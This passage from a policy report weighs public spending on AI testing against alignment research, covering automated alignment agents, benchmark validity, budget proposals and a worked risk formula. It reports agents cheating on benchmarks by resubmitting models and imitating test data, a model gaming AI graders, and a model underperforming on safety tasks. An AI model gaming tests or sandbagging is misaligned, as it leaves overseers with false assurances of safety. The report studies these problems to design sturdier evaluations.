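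The comparison between researchers and agents was not fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents saw their scores and tried about 150 methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, but a researcher might well have fixed this after one trial run. The study is better evidence that agents can cheaply supply promising methods than that they have better ideas than researchers.

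More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. Chen and colleagues found similar scores in 30 such runs and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still depended on human research, because each of these runs began with the survey of published work. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap in a run with the survey and 20.7% in a run without it, though with only one run of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. Still, 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published approach, which suggests that a grant for a new method could lead to many further methods once agents can read about it.

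Chen and colleagues list several other limits. Their results apply only to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and these measurements are imperfect substitutes for observing behaviour in real use. They did not test whether the improvements last through extended training on other tasks. Some methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A search that needs hundreds of attempts would then be slow and expensive, and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

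### What a good test is worth

The search is very cheap for small models. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training and scoring. NIST offers its evaluation scientists up to about $169,000 a year, which would cover the agents for around 175 such searches. The main expense is now paying the person who designs the test and checks that it measures the right thing. Searches on the largest models would cost far more, but so would human research on them.

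An alignment researcher can use a test of how often a model lies or obeys a hidden instruction, but not a test of whether it can hack a network. The tests also have to be quick and automatic. Experts at AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and they could hardly repeat that for each of 150 candidate methods. More money for testing will therefore produce more remedies only if institutes spend part of it on repeatable tests of misbehaviour.

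The Alignment Project already funds some of this work. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the fund's research agenda, AISI asks for tests that other researchers can use to evaluate solutions. Such tests count as measurement under the three-way rule, so a government that paid for many of them could produce more remedies even as a smaller share of its budget counted as remedies.

AI systems may soon make tests easy to produce as well. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating AI. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If that works, good evidence that a test is valid will be harder to get than the test itself. Somebody other than the AI agents would need to provide that evidence, because agents that write both the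 test and the remedy could make the same mistake in each.

Companies also have commercial reasons to build tests for familiar failures such as sycophancy. A public institute has a clearer advantage in keeping tests that no developer has seen.

### How optimising against a test can defeat it

A test that works well for a few methods can fail badly when AI agents try a thousand. Suppose a test passes every method that stops an AI email assistant from obeying hidden instructions, but also passes 5% of the methods that don't. Those 5% may only teach the assistant to recognise the style of the test emails.

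- Researchers try ten carefully chosen methods, and five of them work. The test passes those five and probably none of the others, so a method that passes has about a 95% chance of being real.
- Agents try 1,000 methods, and ten of them work. The test passes those ten and about 50 of the other 990, so a method that passes has only a 17% chance of being real.

The test is the same in both cases, but in practice the second would be even worse, because agents that see their scores can adjust their methods until they find what the test fails to detect.

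A second test with different blind spots would help a lot. If it also passed 5% of the methods that don't work, it would pass the ten real ones and two or three of the 50 others, so about 80% of the survivors would be real. But the agents must not see the results and try again, or they will optimise against the second test too. A public institute could publish one set of tests for researchers and keep another secret for checking finished models, but it would have to limit how often each developer could use the secret set.

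The August study provides some evidence for this precaution. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

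Later models may be harder to manage. In the commentary *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

People cannot easily catch such problems by reading the records. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed a wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and even when they didn't, the score often failed to reflect the purpose of the task.

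### Deciding which research matters

Agents need a score to optimise, and somebody has to decide which scores are worth having. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous blogger frmsaul (2026) wants the field to build many more safety benchmarks for AI systems to work on, but expects people to keep choosing what to measure. It is hard, for example, to score whether a safety method will still work on a more capable model.

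Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could take over part of that judgement. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, in each of which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

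Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, the lowest at about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance, and a score somewhat below 50% doesn't mean a model tends to pick the worse research. But the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a model can be very good at other work without being good at this task.

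It is less clear that TASTE measures good judgement. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the benchmark scores models on their agreement with ten people who had between six months and four years of experience. Those people had about six minutes per proposal in the first round. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Some of the models' errors also look fixable. On 18 pairs of proposals written in answer to the same question, the models scored 17 percentage points higher when Baig and colleagues hid the question, because they had been giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

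The human results should worry grant panels too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. A public fund could, at little cost, have reviewers discuss each proposal and record how confident they are.

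Studies in other fields disagree about which parts of research AI systems do badly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with human papers published in those areas in 2026. The AI systems were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Neither result justifies leaving the whole research process to AI systems yet.

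Bad judgement is especially dangerous when nobody can check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe its next model was safe, which is worse than knowing it had found no solution. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help, and some may not be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, so governments have reason to test automated researchers before relying on their work.

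This changes which grants are worth funding for a ministry. A three-year grant to raise scores on an existing jailbreak benchmark is now hard to justify, because agents can probably do most of that work in a weekend. Grants for people are more valuable where no usable test exists, for example to study failures too rare to show up in ordinary trials, or how an agent's behaviour changes over weeks of work. Some of those projects will produce a new test, which agents can then use to look for remedies. People are also still needed to do and judge theoretical work that may never produce a score. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human experts, so a ministry should check whether people are still needed for this work before it commits to grants that last many years.

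## Proposed budget splits, compared with a worked example

No government or adviser seems to have published a figure for how to divide public money between testing and alignment research. Most proposals with figures set the size of the whole safety budget or of one testing centre. A few itemise their figures in enough detail to estimate a range for the split using the three-way counting rule. Otherwise, anyone who wants a figure has to work it out from assumptions.

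### A share of all AI research

The best-known proposal is to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to do this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in May 2024. They argue that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and that more computing power will not solve safety problems in the way that it improves capabilities. They give no calculation for the one-third figure. They call it comparable to what funders spend on capabilities, although a third is only half as much as the remaining two thirds.

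The third covers two lists of research problems. One is about making AI systems reliably safe, and includes honesty, robustness and interpretability. The other includes tests for dangerous abilities, tests for alignment, and defences against misuse. A ministry could spend the whole third on testing, or none of it, and still meet the target. The paper does give a reason to improve tests, though: current ones can't reliably rule a danger out, so any decision based on them needs a large safety margin, which better tests would reduce.

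In a statement from Oxford, IDAIS (2023), a forum for Chinese and Western AI scientists, asked developers to spend the same third on AI safety. It asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The statement does not divide the government money between testing and alignment either, and that money would also cover governance research.

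Kraprayoon (2025) made a more modest proposal in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. American agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security without a new law. Kraprayoon also proposed a fellowship for young researchers and grant managers, at about $40 million a year including the grants they would award. Kraprayoon argues that companies fix the failures that drive away customers but neglect expensive basic research, defences against hostile states, and dangers that arise when many AI agents interact.

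Kraprayoon's three priorities are the science of AI capabilities and evaluations, the security of hardware and infrastructure, and work on agents. Under the counting rule, the first is mostly measurement, the second is mostly remedies, and the third is both. The memo gives no amount for any of them.

### What experts would do with another $10 million

The closest thing to evidence on marginal value is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which Kraprayoon helped to write. In it, 53 researchers rated 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was the product of its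 two average ratings.

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the top one was about predicting which abilities emerge as AI systems grow. Tests of whether AI systems can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.2, and tests for deception and scheming scored about the same. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which is closer to a remedy than testing is, came fourth with 19.7.

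One different opinion could have reordered these rankings, because nine people rated the oversight of agents but only three or four rated each of the other areas in the top five. About one in ten of the invited researchers took part. They chose which areas to rate according to their expertise, so many were probably judging the value of their own field.

The second question also favours testing, because two years is long enough to build a test but often too short to develop a new alignment method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their framing disadvantages slow or expensive research. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Some were in security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, and the others were in interpretability, such as finding information that a model has learned but does not output. O'Brien and colleagues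 think these areas need larger, multi-year programmes.

The survey gives a small funder with a two-year budget good reason to pay for tests. A government that can commit hundreds of millions over a decade can't draw the same conclusion from it, because respondents were not asked what that much money would buy.

### Budgets for the American testing centre

The most detailed costing is for CAISI. Earlier in 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the staff and computing the centre would need for each task in the government's AI Action Plan assigned to it. The think tank estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It put CAISI's actual funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million government technology loan.

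The $84 million includes four main items:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field
- $10.2 million to distribute findings, shape international standards and work with industry
- $3.5 million to bring experts into government, some of whom would work with researchers on interpretability and control.

The remaining $32 million covers support staff, computing, contracts and other overheads. This calculation leaves them out, as the estimate for AISI did. If the first two items count as measurement and the last two as "both", remedies receive between 0% and 26%. Some standards require protections, so the first item could also count as "both", which would raise the upper figure to 74%. But most of that item is for building tests, so the range of 0% to 26% is more realistic.

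The Institute for Progress expects its tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could later move to other work. This looks optimistic, because developers train their models with known tests in mind. If tests need rebuilding every year or two, the $24.6 million is closer to a permanent cost.

In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the think tank called the $84 million a minimum in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and cited a range of $50–100 million from the America First Policy Institute. They also wanted CAISI to sign contracts with the leading developers, for example to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. The testing centre would then be spending directly on remedies, but they gave no amount.

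The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger centre that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The centre would need a computing facility secure against hostile states, because some tests require a model's weights and others use secret data, such as nuclear weapon designs.

The memo divides the centre's staff by function. Between 40% and 60% would do technical research, which combines evaluations with alignment and interpretability, and 25–35% would do security work, mostly red-teaming and tests for misuse. The rest would be policy and support staff. Excluding policy and support, the share of staff working on remedies (alignment and interpretability) could be anywhere from zero to 71%. The memo calls for alignment research as one of the centre's core functions, but a director could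 follow its staffing plan without hiring anyone to do it.

A congressional discussion draft of the Great American AI Act from June 2026 would authorise a similar sum, $100 million a year, for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions.

### Floors for company computing

The most ambitious percentage applies to companies. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that American developers be required to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The group describes its proposals as tentative.

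The proposal also addresses the difficulty of distinguishing safety research from capability research. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from research done with the 25%. A company that used the 25% for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The floor would start at about 5% and rise only if the research seemed to improve safety without speeding up capabilities much. A public funder could use the same condition for its grants.

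The only prominent figure meant solely for alignment also concerns computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

### Proposed and adopted splits side by side

The table lists these proposals alongside Fox's fund and the estimates for existing budgets. The percentages in the second column have different bases, so they can't be compared with one another. Only the last column measures the same thing in each row.

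| Proposal or budget | Size | Remedies as a share of safety money |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of AI research budgets | Not specified |
| IDAIS | At least a third of AI research budgets | Not specified |
| Kraprayoon | 5–10% of federal AI research money | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project | 25% of company computing | Not specified |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year | 0–71% |
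| Institute for Progress | $84 million a year | 0–26% |
| Fox's Global Alignment Fund | $3.4 billion a year | 100% |
| *Adopted:* AISI, 2026-27 | £60 million a year | 19–52% |
| *Adopted:* US civilian agencies, 2026 | $55–65 million a year | 0–33% |
| *Adopted:* Canada, commitments since 2024 | C$250 million in total | At least 65% |

Most of the rows reflect the organisation's purpose. For example, people who design a testing centre propose spending mostly on tests. None of these figures came from comparing the benefit of an extra pound spent on testing with that of an extra pound spent on research.

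### A worked example

A simple calculation can make that comparison, if only with invented numbers. A government has 100 units of money. It spends T on testing and A on research into remedies. An AI system that is about to go on sale may have a dangerous flaw, and four probabilities decide what happens:

- d is the chance that testing finds the flaw.
- h is the chance that the state can then hold back the release.
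- m is the chance that a remedy works.
- a is the chance that the developer adopts the remedy unprompted, when testing has found nothing.

If testing finds the flaw, the state either stops the release or relies on the remedy. If testing misses it, the only hope is that the developer adopts a working remedy anyway. The share of the risk removed is therefore

d[h + (1 − h)m] + (1 − d)am.

More money raises both d, the chance of finding the flaw, and m, the chance of a working remedy, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The example uses d = 1 − e^(−T/25), where T is spending on testing, so the first 25 units give a 63% chance of finding the flaw and the next 25 add only 23 percentage points. For remedies, it uses m = 0.6(1 − e^(−A/60)), where A is spending on alignment research. As spending grows, m approaches its limit more slowly than d does, and no amount of money raises it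 above 60%. The chance of unprompted adoption, a, is 0.3.

With an even split and h = 0.6, testing would find 86 out of 100 such flaws, and the government would hold back the release in 52 of those cases. Remedies would work for about 12 of the other 35, and for one or two of the 14 flaws that testing missed. Altogether, the government would remove 65% of the risk. With h = 0.1, the government would hold back only nine releases, remedies would work for about 28 flaws, and the total risk removed would fall to 36%.

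| Testing/research | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance a remedy works | Risk removed if h = 0.6 | Risk removed if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 55% | 44% | 49% | 33% |
| 50/50 | 86% | 34% | 65% | 36% |
| 80/20 | 96% | 17% | 64% | 24% |

Moving from 50/50 to 80/20 makes testers slightly better at finding flaws and halves the chance of a working remedy. This barely affects a state that can usually stop a release, because it doesn't often need the remedy, but a state that usually can't stop one loses a third of its protection. On these numbers, 80/20 is better than an even split only if h is above about 0.63.

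The best split is about 62/38 when h = 0.6 and 39/61 when h = 0.1. In both cases an even split comes within about one percentage point of the best result, so a ministry that doesn't know its h loses little by starting there.

The results are different for a government that has already spent money. Suppose it has put 50 units into testing and 20 into research, and gets another 10. If h = 0.1, spending the 10 units on research removes a further 5.4% of the original risk, compared with 0.9% for testing. If h = 0.6, the two are nearly equal, at 2.6% for research and 2.8% for testing. These figures illustrate the critics' argument about marginal value, which is persuasive only when the state is weak.

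### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The formula overstates the value of testing because it assumes that developers always try the remedy once testers find a flaw, even if the state cannot require it. That may be realistic for an easy fix, such as a new filter, but not for one that delays a launch. If a finding doesn't change what developers do unless the state holds back the release, they adopt the remedy only 30% of the time in either case.

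With h = 0.1, the three splits then remove 18%, 18% and 14% of the risk, and the best split is about 34/66. With h = 0.6, they remove 42%, 57% and 60%, so a state that can act clearly does better by spending heavily on testing. If h were zero, testing would achieve nothing and the whole budget should go to research. This version is closer to Alfour's argument.

Tests may also improve more slowly than the formula assumes. The Institute for Progress considers testing for hidden backdoors an open research problem, and thinks CAISI could employ many more people on it before returns diminished. If money for testing pays off as slowly as money for research (60 instead of 25 in the formula for d), 80/20 is the best of the three splits at h = 0.6, with 51% compared with 46% for an even split. At h = 0.1, the even split is still best, with 27% compared with 20% for 80/20. The percentages depend heavily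 on the assumptions, but in each version a lower h moves the best split towards research.

Nobody has measured h for a real government. Britain's value is probably near the lower figure, since AISI relies on voluntary access. The EU's could be near the higher one, but the Commission has not yet used its new power to keep a model off the market. The American government restrained two models in June 2026, so its h may be high when the White House wants to act and close to zero otherwise.

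New laws could change these values. In 2026 a bipartisan US bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. That would raise h. Other proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, would mainly raise d. According to Fist and colleagues, the act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The government needs to spend less on finding dangers that developers have to report.

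### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most important omission is time, because it assumes that tests and remedies are ready on the same day. If the dangerous system arrives next year, most new research will be too late, and m is close to zero whatever the government spends on research now. A state with h = 0.1 could then remove at most 10% of the risk. The formula also assumes that holding back a release removes the danger permanently, although open-weight models may catch up within months. A temporary hold is worth less than a permanent one, which is a reason to spend more on research while the hold lasts.

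Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a fuller model that accounts for when money is spent. It describes one company during the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Safety knowledge makes every later month less dangerous, so money spent early protects more. In Gan's main scenario, spending more on safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers give up about two months' worth of AI services. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate from data, and Gan's model doesn't separate testing from alignment research.

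Gan finds that a regulator who fixes the share for safety before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless that research also makes AI more capable. If every unit of research in the worked example raised the remaining risk by 0.1%, then with h = 0.1 the 20/80 split would remove 28% of the risk instead of 33%, and the even split would remove 33% instead of 36%. Spillovers can also be helpful. Automated alignment researchers need good tests to find remedies, so some testing money would raise m as well as d.

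Private money can change the best public split more than either kind of spillover can. If philanthropists and companies added 40 units of research, the best split at h = 0.1 would move from 39/61 to about 52/48. If developers had to pay for 40 units of testing instead, it would move to about 12/88. A ministry therefore has to know what others are funding before choosing its own split.

The formula also leaves out false reassurance. In the formula, a flaw that testers miss is no more dangerous than one that nobody looked for, but in practice a developer may drop a precaution because a respected institute found nothing. If developers never adopted a remedy after a test that found nothing, the 20/80 split at h = 0.1 would remove 27% of the risk instead of 33%, while the even split would remove only about one percentage point less. False reassurance does the most damage when people trust limited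 testing, which is a particular risk for a small institute with a good reputation.
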